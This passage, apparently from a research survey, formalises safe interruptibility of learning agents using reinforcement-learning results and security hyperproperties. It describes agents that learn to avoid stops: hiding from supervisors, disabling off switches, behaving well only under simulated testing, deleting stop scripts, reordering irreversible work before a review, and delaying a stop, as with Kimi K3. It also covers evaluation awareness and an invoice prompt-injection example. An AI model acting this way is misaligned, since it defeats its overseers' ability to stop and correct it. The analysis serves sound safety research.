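Many practical systems therefore use independent learners, which keep values only for their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a small game to prove that a neutral rule is not enough for these agents. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Both agents use Q-learning, and B's table currently gives 1 the higher value.

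When A plays 0, it earns a reward only if B also plays 0. For that, B has to escape the interruption, explore, and happen to pick 0, which has probability

(1 − θ) × ε/2

where ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 with θ = 0.9. If B's table favoured 0 instead, the probability would drop from 0.95 to 0.095. Either way, what A learns about its own action depends on how often somebody overrides B. A cannot correct for this, because it can't tell an overridden partner from one that chose to play 1.

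To fix this, El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that after each step every agent receives a signal showing whether anyone was interrupted, and they delete the interrupted steps before the agents learn. In the game, this leaves only steps on which B chose freely, so B plays 0 on a fraction ε/2 of them, whatever the value of θ. In the road example, Bob's car would discard the steps on which Adam braked. Keeping its distance would then earn 1 and tailgating 0.9, so it would keep its distance. With this pruning, independent learners that use a neutral rule and explore enough satisfy the definition.

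In the example that Orseau and Armstrong cite, deleting interrupted episodes biased the estimates because the interruption depended on how the episode turned out, and the deletions removed the bad outcomes. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias by assuming that whether a step is interrupted is settled before its reward and next state, so the steps left after pruning are a fair sample of what the action leads to. They show that the bias returns without this assumption. If interruptions happen only when an agent arrives in a certain state, pruning deletes every arrival there, and the agent learns as if that state were unreachable.

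Human operators often react to what has just happened, so it matters which steps the software labels as interrupted. Suppose an operator presses the button whenever a robot drops a box. If the software labels the step with the drop as interrupted, pruning removes every drop from the robot's experience. If it labels only the following steps, when the operator controls the robot, the drops stay in the robot's experience.

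### When there is more than one place to settle

Even when each update is independent of interruptions, the course of learning as a whole may still depend on them. Interruptions determine which states the agents visit and which entries they update most. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if the agents could settle into several equilibria, this influence may push them towards a particular one.

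The matching game has two equilibria, since the agents can agree on 0 or on 1. Suppose both agents observe joint actions, all entries start at zero, and operators keep forcing both agents to play 1. The agents then update the entry for "both play 1" far more often, so it rises towards its true value of 1 sooner than the entry for "both play 0". When the interruptions stop, the agents will keep playing 1 as long as that entry stays higher. Without the interruptions, they could equally have settled on 0. Each update meets the definition, but the complete interrupted and uninterrupted runs would differ.

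This matters more for neural networks, because all of a network's estimates share the same parameters. Training heavily on some states can therefore distort its estimates for others, whereas changing one entry in a table doesn't change the rest. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave this case open, but they warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggest training more often on experiences from long after the last interruption.

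### The learned policy as a function of the overrides

Langlois and Everitt look at the result of learning instead of its individual steps. They treat a learning algorithm as a function that takes the rule for overriding actions and returns the learned policy. An algorithm ignores interruptions if changing the rule leaves the learned policy the same.

They formalize this by adding a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual model of an environment. It gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case when they depend only on the current state. But P_A can depend on the entire policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation first, or one who inspects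 the network's internal activity and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. It can also represent worn-out motors and errors from compressing a network to fit its hardware.

A learning algorithm has a response incentive if its objective favours adapting the policy to P_A. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two forms. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that steer towards situations where overrides interfere less, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that prevent an override in the current situation, for example by making a network look harmless to someone inspecting it.

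Which incentives exist depends on the equations that the algorithm tries to satisfy. Three common objectives agree in an ordinary environment and come apart once somebody modifies the actions:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy that collects the most reward in practice, overrides included.
- Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, values each action as if the best available action will always follow. P_A does not appear in its equations.
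- The policy-value objective, the basis of Sarsa, values each action as if the agent's own policy will follow, and requires the policy to choose the action with the highest value. The next action can come either from the policy itself (the virtual version) or from what actually happens (the empirical version).

| Objective | Algorithm | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
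|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, virtual | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, empirical | Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |

Ordinary Sarsa has only one of the incentives because it accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores any override of the action it is choosing now.

The empirical version may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 earns 2 and ends the episode, action 2 earns −2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Otherwise, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. But if it always does, the supervisor intervenes and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2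 = −0.8, so the agent should stop choosing it. No policy is consistent with its own values, so Sarsa has nothing to converge to.

Both incentives appeared in their experiment with a supervisor who tested each policy in simulation. Ordinary Sarsa responded through the state, by retreating to the simulation. The evolution strategy responded through the policy, by behaving well in the simulation, and it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others to learn this. The training curves also show how little the other three algorithms were optimising for reward. All three began with the honest policy, because of how the code broke ties, and earned close to 2 per episode. Their reward then fell during training, to about −3 for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa and about 1 for ordinary Sarsa.

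### What this means for policy gradients

Reinforcement learning for language-model agents mostly uses policy-gradient methods. These adjust the model directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference between the actual and expected outcomes is called the advantage.

Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in an environment with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The less probability the policy gives an action, the more likely that action is to happen. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE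 behaves differently from every algorithm they analysed, and leave a precise account to future work.

That puzzle arises when something replaces the agent's actions. People usually stop a language-model agent by ending its run or sending it a message, neither of which replaces the words it has already produced. The stop is then an ordinary part of the environment, and the policy gradient favours whatever behaviour collects the most reward with the stops in place. This is reward maximisation, which creates both adversarial incentives.

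If a supervisor replaces actions, a natural precaution is to exclude those steps from the update. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), which uses language models to guide simulated robots, shows that this can happen automatically, because the policy gradient is zero for any step where an override fully replaces the policy's choice. The paper also warns that the agent learns nothing from those steps, so it can remain unreliable in states where overrides are frequent. A common fix is to train the agent to imitate the override, but that makes the learned policy depend on interruptions by design.

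Conrad and colleagues explicitly exclude overridden steps when they train their drones with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The part of the system that estimates future reward still learns from the whole flight, including the overridden steps.

Excluding the interrupted steps does not remove the incentive to avoid them, because an interruption still lowers the return credited to the steps before it. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state environment, if the agent always leaves s₁ and a supervisor always forces it back from s₂, its rewards alternate between 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return from s₁ is 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33. Staying in s₁ for one step first would raise it to 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 1.57. Staying therefore has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. The supervisor never interrupts the agent in s₁, so excluding the interrupted steps does not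 change this update.

Conrad and colleagues' results cannot show whether their drones would learn such avoidance. During training, the researchers chose the start and length of each override at random, regardless of what the drone was doing, so no behaviour could have prevented an override.

### How the training software records a stop

Even without a penalty for being stopped, an agent can learn to avoid stops if the software treats them as the end of the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test they gave no penalty for being stopped, so the lander should have kept its initial policy. But the software recorded each stop as a termination, meaning that no further reward was possible. The lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate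 collapsed.

Their remedy is to record a truncation instead. The run still ends, but the learner adds the estimated value of continuing from there. If r is the reward for the last step and s′ the state it led to, the learning target changes from r to r + γV(s′). This resembles Safe-Sarsa, which also learns as if the agent were about to continue.

Pronovost and colleagues want the lander to learn from stops rather than be indifferent to them, and in their main experiments each stop carries a penalty of 1. Their comparisons show that learning can go badly wrong when avoiding stops is the only goal. When a supervisor intervened if the lander descended too fast near the ground, one existing method learned to stay away from the ground altogether. All of these experiments used control tasks and an off-policy algorithm, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't establish what happens in language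 models.

### Length limits as a test case

Language models face a simpler kind of interruption during training, when the software cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). A cut-off answer earned 0, even if it was on course to be correct. At first the limit cut off about 40% of answers. Over the first 100 training steps, the model's overall accuracy rose, mainly because far fewer answers ran into the limit. Accuracy on the answers it did finish fell sharply, so the model was learning to avoid the cutoff before it learned to do better mathematics.

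The report explains this by splitting the reward on each problem into two factors:

average reward = (share of answers finished) × (accuracy of finished answers)

If the model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, its average reward is 0.42. The average rises to 0.54 if it finishes 90% and gets only 60% of those right. Training can therefore raise the reward by making answers shorter and less accurate.

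The Skywork team tried two ways of excluding the cut-off answers. Their training method gives the model several attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average. One variant left the cut-off answers in the average but did not train on them. Accuracy on finished answers still dropped sharply early on, because the cut-off answers lowered the average. If two of four attempts are finished and correct and the other two are cut off, the average is 0.5, so both finished answers count as better than average and the model learns to finish.

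The other variant also removed the cut-off answers from the average. In the same example, the finished answers then score no higher than the average of 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With this variant, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, while the share of cut-off answers increased and overall accuracy fell. The model no longer had a reason to avoid the limit. This is the closest of these results to the indifference that safe interruptibility requires. However, deleting whole answers brings back the bias that careful pruning avoids, because a long-winded approach that often hits the limit is judged only when it finishes.

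In the end, the team kept all the answers in training and penalised those that were cut off. This reduced the average length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy, and did not hold back later training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes another system for training language models, reports that excluding cut-off answers made training more stable and improved performance. It also proposes a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit. Both teams chose by performance, which is reasonable for a length limit because developers are happy for a model to avoid it by being brief, but they would not want an agent to avoid a human's stop button.

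None of these works proves that a language model trained by policy gradients will learn independently of interruptions. The proofs for Q-learning and related algorithms assume that the agent stores its value estimates in a table, and they use estimates of what would happen if the agent carried on. Training that scores only finished runs has no such estimate for a run that somebody stopped. Developers could get one by restarting a copy of the run from where it stopped and letting the model finish in a test environment, but only if they can reproduce everything the agent was interacting with.

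## Writing the requirement as a noninterference property

Every definition so far refers to something inside the learner, such as its values, its table or its update rule. A company that deploys a finished agent may see only what the agent observes and does. Researchers in computer security can state requirements using only observations and actions, and can specify precisely how much evidence is needed to show that a system violates them.

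### Requirements on one run and on many

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set T of all the runs it could produce. Each run is infinite, and if a program stops, its final state simply repeats. A trace property is a requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own. Formally it is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set:

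T ⊆ P

"Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because examining a single run is enough to tell whether it broke the rule.

A limit on the mean response time over all runs is different. A run with a ten-second response may be acceptable if the other runs are fast enough. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs. Formally it is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if

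T ∈ H

Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which accepts exactly those sets whose runs are all in P. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, because removing runs from a system can break them but can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes runs until the program always outputs the secret bit, its possible outputs depend on the secret.

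A trace property is a safety property if every violation shows up in a finite piece of a run and nothing that happens later can repair it. The network write is an example. A trace property is a liveness property if any finite piece of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Every request eventually gets a response" is an example, since a missing response could still come later.

A requirement is a safety hyperproperty if every violation can be shown by a finite set of finite runs, and no system that can produce those runs meets the requirement. If k runs are always enough, the requirement is k-safety. Ordinary safety is 1-safety, and showing a violation of 2-safety takes at most two runs. Some requirements need more. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. If each run reveals only one share, it takes k runs to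 show the violation.

With hyperliveness, by contrast, every finite set of finite runs is compatible with some system that meets the requirement. The limit on mean response time is an example, because enough fast runs could make up for any slow ones seen so far. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

### Deleting the secret inputs

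Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. In their model, several users send commands to a shared machine. The commands change the machine's state, which determines what each user sees. A group G of users does not interfere with another group if nothing G does affects what the other group sees.

To test this, take any sequence of commands w and delete every command that came from G. Call what is left p(w). Run both sequences from the machine's initial state. Every user u in the other group must see the same thing at the end:

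output to u after w = output to u after p(w)

Suppose a general saves a secret file and a clerk then checks the free disk space. If the clerk sees less free space than they would have seen had the general not saved the file, the machine fails the test, even though the clerk never opened the file.

Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Clarkson and Schneider show that for deterministic machines it is also a hypersafety property. Two finite runs demonstrate a violation if they have the same public inputs but different public outputs, and one of them has no secret inputs.

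### Interruption as the secret input

For an agent, the operator's interruptions correspond to the secret inputs and the agent's work to the public outputs. The test is whether the agent does the same work when the interruptions are deleted from the run.

Noninterference requires that a secret have no effect on the public outputs, but a stop signal has to affect what the agent does. If the requirement is applied literally to the stop signal, an agent that ignores its stop button satisfies it and an agent that stops when told violates it.

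Security researchers had a similar problem with login programs, which have to reveal whether a password was correct, although strict noninterference forbids it. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, solve it by comparing only runs that agree on whether the password was correct, and requiring everything the public can see in those runs to match. This makes the permitted influence part of the condition for comparing runs. For an agent, the corresponding step is to compare two runs only until a signal arrives.

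Goguen and Meseguer had already allowed for conditions of this kind. In their conditional noninterference, the test deletes a command only if the commands before it meet some condition, such as "no signal has arrived yet". Their version is stricter than a comparison that ends at the signal, because the deleted commands must make no difference after the signal too.

Goguen and Meseguer also give a rule that can be applied to who may interrupt an agent. In their example, a single security officer can change other users' permissions, and the same commands have no effect when anyone else uses them. Similarly, stop requests from anyone but an authorised operator should have no effect on an agent's work. This requirement is noninterference without any exception, and it covers the planted stop requests in the ShutdownMod tests. But Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out how to establish who a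 user is, which mattered a great deal in those tests.

### Obedience

The requirement on agents can now be written as three clauses: obedience, no anticipation and clean resumption. They are a reconstruction from published parts, not a definition taken from any one work. To begin with, assume that the agent's inputs completely determine its actions. At each step t it receives

- the task input xₜ, which covers its instructions and everything it observes about the work
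- the interruption cue cₜ, if there is one
- the signal sₜ, which is 1 while an authorised person is interrupting the agent and 0 otherwise

and then takes an action aₜ. Obedience requires that, in every run and at every step,

if sₜ = 1, then aₜ is in Stop

where Stop is the set of actions that the interruption policy allows.

This is a trace property, specifically a safety property, because a single forbidden action during an interruption violates it permanently. If the agent only had to stop eventually, the requirement would be a liveness property, and Kimi K3, which delayed stopping until it had submitted its fix, would not have violated it. Adding a deadline, such as stopping within two steps, makes it a safety property again.

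The signal can also take more than two values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to provide graduated interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. Each intervention would have its own set of allowed actions. It also makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Obedience does not cover that duty because it restricts only the agent's actions.

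### No anticipation

The second clause says that a cue alone must not change what the agent does. For any two runs and any step t, with primes marking the inputs and actions of one of them,

if x₁…xₜ = x′₁…x′ₜ and no signal has arrived in either run by step t, then aₜ = a′ₜ

The cues in the two runs may differ in any way, but the actions must be the same until the task inputs differ or a signal arrives.

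HyperLTL, the logic that Clarkson and colleagues introduced for requirements on several runs at once, can express this in one line:

∀π ∀π′: (actions agree) W (task inputs differ, or signal in π, or signal in π′)

Here π and π′ stand for runs, and W means that the left side holds until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does. HyperLTL can express many security policies, though *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) notes that many hyperproperties cannot be expressed in it.

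The no-anticipation clause is a 2-safety property. If an agent violates it, two finite runs that end at the first differing action are enough to show the violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Removing runs cannot create such a pair, so an agent that meets the clause will still meet it if its developers only rule out some of its behaviour.

The clause closely resembles a property called observational determinism. Under the definition Clarkson and Schneider give in the 2008 version of *Hyperproperties*, if two runs have the same first j − 1 public events, their jth public events must also match, unless both are inputs. This property implies no anticipation if the cues are the only secrets and the comparison ends when a signal arrives.

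Researchers have recently applied similar properties to language-model agents. *PerMIT* (2026) is about protecting an agent's stored memory from tampering. It gives a machine-checked proof that, if the outside inputs and everything the user saw and decided are held fixed, untrusted memory has no further effect on the agent's behaviour. The no-anticipation requirement has the same form, with the cue in place of the memory. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a rule on what agents may disclose is a 2-safety property, so no rule about single runs can express it.

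*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) is the closest match in subject. It classifies evaluation awareness as a 2-safety property, where a model is evaluation-aware if it behaves differently when it believes someone is observing it. A sign of being observed is much like a sign of a possible interruption, and the two are nearly the same for the delivery vehicle that should not behave differently when watched.

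### Clean resumption

Neither of these clauses restricts the agent after an interruption ends. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which discusses safeguards for large groups of interacting agents, asks for procedures that let an activity resume robustly if the interruption proves unwarranted. To resume cleanly, the released agent must act as it would have from the same point if it had not been interrupted.

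The interrupted run is behind the other one, so the clause cannot compare them at the same step number. HyperLTL compares runs in lockstep, a limitation that Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez, in *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*, set out to remove. Instead, let K(r, t) describe the state of the task at step t of run r, including what is finished, what remains and the condition of everything the agent is working on. Suppose the operator releases the agent at step u of run r, and nobody has interrupted run r′ by step v. As long as no new signal arrives in either run, for every n,

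if K(r, u) = K(r′, v) and xᵤ₊ᵢ = x′ᵥ₊ᵢ for i = 0, …, n, then aᵤ₊ₙ = a′ᵥ₊ₙ

This is also 2-safety, provided that K depends only on what has happened so far.

The clause does not constrain an interrupted agent if no uninterrupted run ever reaches the same state of the task. That could happen if an operator rearranges the files during a pause. A different version would cover this case by requiring every interrupted run to have an uninterrupted counterpart that continues in the same way. But finite evidence could never refute that version, because the counterpart might be a run that nobody has seen yet. It is hyperliveness, by the same argument Clarkson and Schneider make about security policies of this form.

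If designers care only about the final result, the evidence of a violation must come from completed runs, because an unfinished run may still come out right. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a similar result for a property that protects agents from prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data they read). Two completed runs are enough to show any violation of that property, but it is not hypersafety when the evidence is limited to unfinished runs.

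### The irreversible batch

An agent can obey every stop signal and still violate the no-anticipation condition. In a constructed example, an agent has to move customer records from an old database to a new one in three batches, and its instructions allow any order. An operator can undo batches A and B, but nobody can undo batch C because it deletes the original records as it goes. The agent normally works in the order A, B, C, but if it reads a notice that a reviewer may stop the job after the first batch, it starts with C.

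| Run | Notice of a review | Stop signal | Batches carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | A, B, C |
| 2 | Yes | None | C, A, B |
| 3 | No | After the first batch | A |
| 4 | Yes | After the first batch | C |

In every run in the table, the agent follows its instructions and stops whenever the reviewer tells it to. Runs 1 and 2 have the same task inputs and no signal, but the agent's first actions differ, which violates the no-anticipation condition. The harm occurs in run 4, where the agent stops when told, but too late to save the original records.

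A common way of posing the shutdown problem would not rule out this agent. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button and that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The agent in the example meets both conditions, because it leaves the reviewer free to press the button and only makes sure that pressing it achieves less. Conversely, an agent that disables its button at the start of every job, whether or not it has received notice, would fail Thornley's conditions but meet the no-anticipation condition.

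An agent that always starts with C would also meet the clause, because the prospect of a review does not affect its order. That order may still be bad, and designers need a separate trace property to rule it out, such as "do the irreversible batch last".

The no-anticipation clause also forbids helpful reactions. Suppose an agent normally does C at whatever point is most efficient, but leaves it until last when it reads that a review is coming. Most people would welcome that change, but it still breaks the clause. Similarly, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown requests from Thornley's conditions, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In the transfer example, the simplest remedy is to tell the agent to leave C until last in every job. Otherwise, the designers have to write the exception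 into the comparison, as with the login program.

### What has to vary between the runs

It may seem more natural to compare a run that someone interrupts with one that nobody interrupts, and to keep everything else the same. Before the signal arrives, this comparison cannot find anything. A deterministic agent's action is some function f of what it has received so far:

aₜ = f(x₁…xₜ, c₁…cₜ, s₁…sₜ)

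If two runs have the same task inputs and the same cues, and no signal has arrived in either, then f receives the same values in both and returns the same action, whatever f is. Every agent that cannot see the future therefore passes, including the one that rushes to do batch C. In the table, runs 2 and 4 differ only in the signal and both start with C, while runs 1 and 3 both start with A. Detecting this agent requires comparing a run with the notice to a run without it.

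So something that reaches the agent before the signal has to vary. For the transfer agent, this is the notice. It could also be the rate of interruptions, but only if the rate appears in something the agent reads or in the experience it learns from. If a tester privately decides to stop half of all jobs instead of one in a hundred, an agent that has not yet been through any of those jobs will behave exactly as before.

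The warehouse robot case requires comparing training histories. The robot stays indoors without reading any notice, because the shutdowns during training changed the function f. The usual test for noninterference would miss this change. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, list the assumptions behind the 1982 model, including that the machine's initial state contains no sensitive information and that information comes in only through commands. A trained agent does not fit these assumptions, because its initial state contains everything that training left behind, possibly including the effects of a hundred shutdowns.

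The remedy is to treat the training history as another input. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, reached a similar conclusion about security models in general: to treat causes properly, they have to count programs as explicit inputs to the system. In a learning agent, training writes the program. If L(h) is what the agent learns from history h, the requirement becomes

f with L(h) gives the same actions as f with L(h′)

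for any histories h and h′ that differ only in their interruptions, given the same task inputs.

The difficult part is the condition that the two histories "differ only in their interruptions", because they contain different experience after the first forced action, and even an ideal learner might learn different things from them. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by comparing single updates, and Orseau and Armstrong avoid it by comparing two continuations of one history.

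### Agents that act at random

Language models usually choose their words by sampling, so the same agent may do different things in two identical situations. It would then break no anticipation even without any difference in the cues. The natural repair is to compare the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. For any action a, and any two sequences of cues c and c′, as long as no signal has arrived,

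P(aₜ = a | x₁…xₜ, c₁…cₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) = P(aₜ = a | x₁…xₜ, c′₁…c′ₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

This adapts a definition of probabilistic noninterference by the security researcher James Gray. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) presents it as a requirement that the probability of the next public output, given all the inputs and outputs so far, stay the same when the secret inputs are removed from that history. For the agent, this means that once we know what it was asked to do and what it has done, learning the cue should not help us predict its next action.

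Suppose the transfer agent now chooses its first batch at random. Without a notice, it starts with A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. With a notice, it starts with C with probability 0.9 and with A or B with probability 0.05 each. The agent breaks the probabilistic clause, because the notice raises its probability of starting with C from 1/3 to 0.9.

A weaker requirement concerns only which runs are possible. Generalized noninterference, one of the properties that Clarkson and Schneider classify, requires that any secret inputs can occur together with any public behaviour the system is capable of. The transfer agent satisfies this if every order of the batches remains possible with or without the notice, so someone who sees it start with C can't be certain that it read a notice. The Purdue University slides show how weak such a guarantee can be. In their example, a system hides a message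 by combining each bit with a random bit. The system still meets a requirement about possibilities alone when the random bit is 0 in 99% of cases, even though nearly all of the message is then readable.

The evidence needed to refute the probabilistic clause depends on what a run records. Clarkson and Schneider let each state include the probabilities of the next step. Probabilistic noninterference is then hypersafety if the system has finitely many states, although refuting it may take more than two runs because an output's probability can be spread over many internal paths. With infinitely many states, it may not be hypersafety, because there may be no finite set of runs that determines the probability.

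Xu assumes instead that an observer sees only the responses. If the same responses can occur under both conditions, any finite sample could have come from a system that treats the two conditions alike, so equality of the probabilities is not a k-safety property for any k. The two results are compatible because they assume different observers. A developer who can read a language model's probability for each next word is closer to Clarkson and Schneider's case, while an outside tester who sees only finished answers is in Xu's.

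### Where the two learning definitions belong

The same classes apply to the definitions by Orseau and Armstrong and by El Mhamdi and colleagues. Neither paper uses these classes, so this classification is also a reconstruction.

Orseau and Armstrong require the gap between the optimal policy's value and the base policy's value to tend to 0. Each value is an average over everything that might happen next, so it depends on runs that never took place, and the requirement is therefore not a trace property of what the agent saw and did. The definition also covers every interruption scheme, and each scheme produces a different system. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a requirement on several systems is equivalent to a hyperproperty of one combined system.

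The requirement concerns a limit, so finitely many finite runs cannot refute it. Suppose we have records of a robot sorting boxes indoors in a known environment, and the longest record has N steps. An agent that acts at random for the first N steps and follows the optimal policy from then on could have produced all of these records. Its gap is 0 after step N under any interruption scheme, so it satisfies the definition. The same argument works for any finite set of records, which makes the definition hyperliveness in this setting. Clarkson and Schneider place "every run eventually contains only good states" in the same class. A gap that tends to 0 must eventually stay within every positive margin, and for each margin this is a requirement of the same kind.

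The definition by El Mhamdi and colleagues has two conditions, which belong to different classes of property. The exploration condition requires that the agents never stop trying any joint action. This is a liveness property, because an untried action may still be tried later. The condition on updates is a 2-safety property if updates are deterministic, because two short runs that differ only in θ and end in different tables prove a violation. If updates involve chance, this condition behaves like probabilistic noninterference. In their matching game, θ changes agent A's chance of a reward for playing 0. Someone who knows the probabilities can see the violation after one step, but someone who sees only the rewards needs many repetitions to become confident of it.

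A team that wants to test Orseau and Armstrong's requirement therefore has to add a deadline, for example that the gap must be below 0.1 after 10,000 steps. Clarkson and Schneider describe a similar change, in which replacing the limit on mean response time with a maximum for each run gives an ordinary safety property. But the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa show only that the gap eventually closes, without bounding how long that takes.

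## Which differences between the runs are allowed

No two runs of an agent are alike in every respect. Clocks and network delays differ even when nobody interrupts, and a run with a notice of a review contains at least the notice. The requirement that two runs match therefore means little until somebody chooses an observation function, the rule that says which of their features must match. If obs(r) is what the function keeps of run r, the requirement on a pair of runs is

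obs(r) = obs(r′)

Every agent passes if the function keeps nothing, and every agent fails if it keeps everything. Between these extremes, whether an agent passes can depend on which function is chosen. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* includes an example from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with a prompt containing a secret access code, and a language model decides who gets in. In a replay of recorded games, the model's decisions passed the paper's integrity test, but they would have failed if the game's log entry for each attempt had counted as an effect.

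### Actions, effects and outcomes

Comparing actions is the strictest practical choice. It is often too strict for language-model agents, which may word the same email differently or list the same folder with a different command. A tester can instead compare the agent's effects on the world outside it, such as payments, sent messages and deletions.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* counts a request to a tool as an effect only if the monitor that supervises the agent allows it. This makes sense for attacks, since a blocked payment harms nobody, but it suits interruption less well. Suppose an agent reads that someone may stop it, tries to delete the stop script, and is blocked by the monitor. Its effects are the same as in a run without the notice, but its operators would want to know about the attempt. An observation function for safe interruptibility should therefore keep attempts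 to disable the stop mechanism, even when they fail.

The paper also allows an effect abstraction, which replaces each effect with a coarser description or drops it. An email could be described by only its recipient and attachments, so that rewording it doesn't count as a difference. But then the comparison would also miss an email in which the agent talks a reviewer out of stopping it. The abstraction probably has to keep the wording of messages to people who can stop the agent.

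A coarse choice is to compare only final outcomes. The agent in the batch-transfer example passes that test because the new database looks the same whichever batch the agent moved first. Orseau and Armstrong compare expected reward, which is coarser still. Comparing outcomes is enough if every run reaches its end, but people install a stop button because some runs should be stopped before then.

### Paying after "cancel"

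Even a full list of effects can leave out something important. In another example from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and later sends "cancel". The user's messages are trusted inputs, while the invoice is untrusted because an attacker may have written it. In an ordinary run, the trusted inputs and effects occur in this order:

task, pay Bob £100, cancel

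Now an attacker gets the agent to delay the payment:

task, cancel, pay Bob £100

Both runs have the same trusted inputs, "task" and "cancel", and the same single effect, so comparing inputs and effects separately finds no difference. Only a list of both in the order they occurred shows that the money went out after the user cancelled.

The paper is about prompt injection and about programs split between an enclave (a protected area of a processor) and an untrusted host. It does not discuss interruption, so applying it here is an inference, in which the interruption cue replaces the attacker's text. Suppose an agent normally deletes some old records at four o'clock. One day it reads that the reviewer leaves at five, and it delays the deletion until ten past five. The agent's effects are the same as usual and in the same order. If the record of the run also includes the reviewer signing off,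 the deletion now comes after that event instead of before it.

The table shows which observation functions would catch three differences between a pair of runs.

| What must match | Blocked attempt to delete the stop script | Irreversible batch moved to the front | Payment after "cancel" instead of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task inputs and actions, in order | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Trusted inputs and effects, in order | Missed | Caught | Caught |
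| Effects alone, in order | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Final outcome | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Requiring the exact order can also be too strict, since it rarely matters which of two files an agent copies first. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a looser version, in which neighbouring effects may swap if they are independent. For interruption, whether two effects are independent must also depend on what happens if the agent is stopped between them. In the batch-transfer example, A and B may swap because an operator who stops the job between them can undo whichever one has happened, but C may not swap with either because, if C comes first, the stop comes too late.

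### Comparing with a reference system

An agent's runs can be acceptable even if they differ from each other. One way to judge them is to compare them with the runs of a reference system, whose behaviour the designers already accept. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* bases its main property, relative integrity, on this comparison. For prompt injection, the reference system follows the same plan as the real agent but never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted content.

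The property applies to any two runs of the real agent that have the same trusted inputs but different interleaved records. For each of them, the reference must have some run with the same record. The reference may read different untrusted content to get there. Take an agent that has to pay an invoice and obeys whatever the invoice says:

- If the invoice says to change the payee to Mallory, the agent passes. The reference would make the same payment from an invoice that simply named Mallory as payee.
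- If the invoice says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the agent fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.
- If the invoice says to delete Bob's email afterwards, the agent fails, because the reference never deletes anything in this task.

For interruption, the reference could be the same agent with every cue removed. This would be a weaker requirement than equality, as the changed payee illustrates. Suppose the reference starts with batch C whenever an untrusted log file reports that a disk is nearly full. An agent that starts with C because it has read about a review would pass, since the reference can produce the same record for another reason. Designers who care why the agent chose that order need the stricter requirement of equality.

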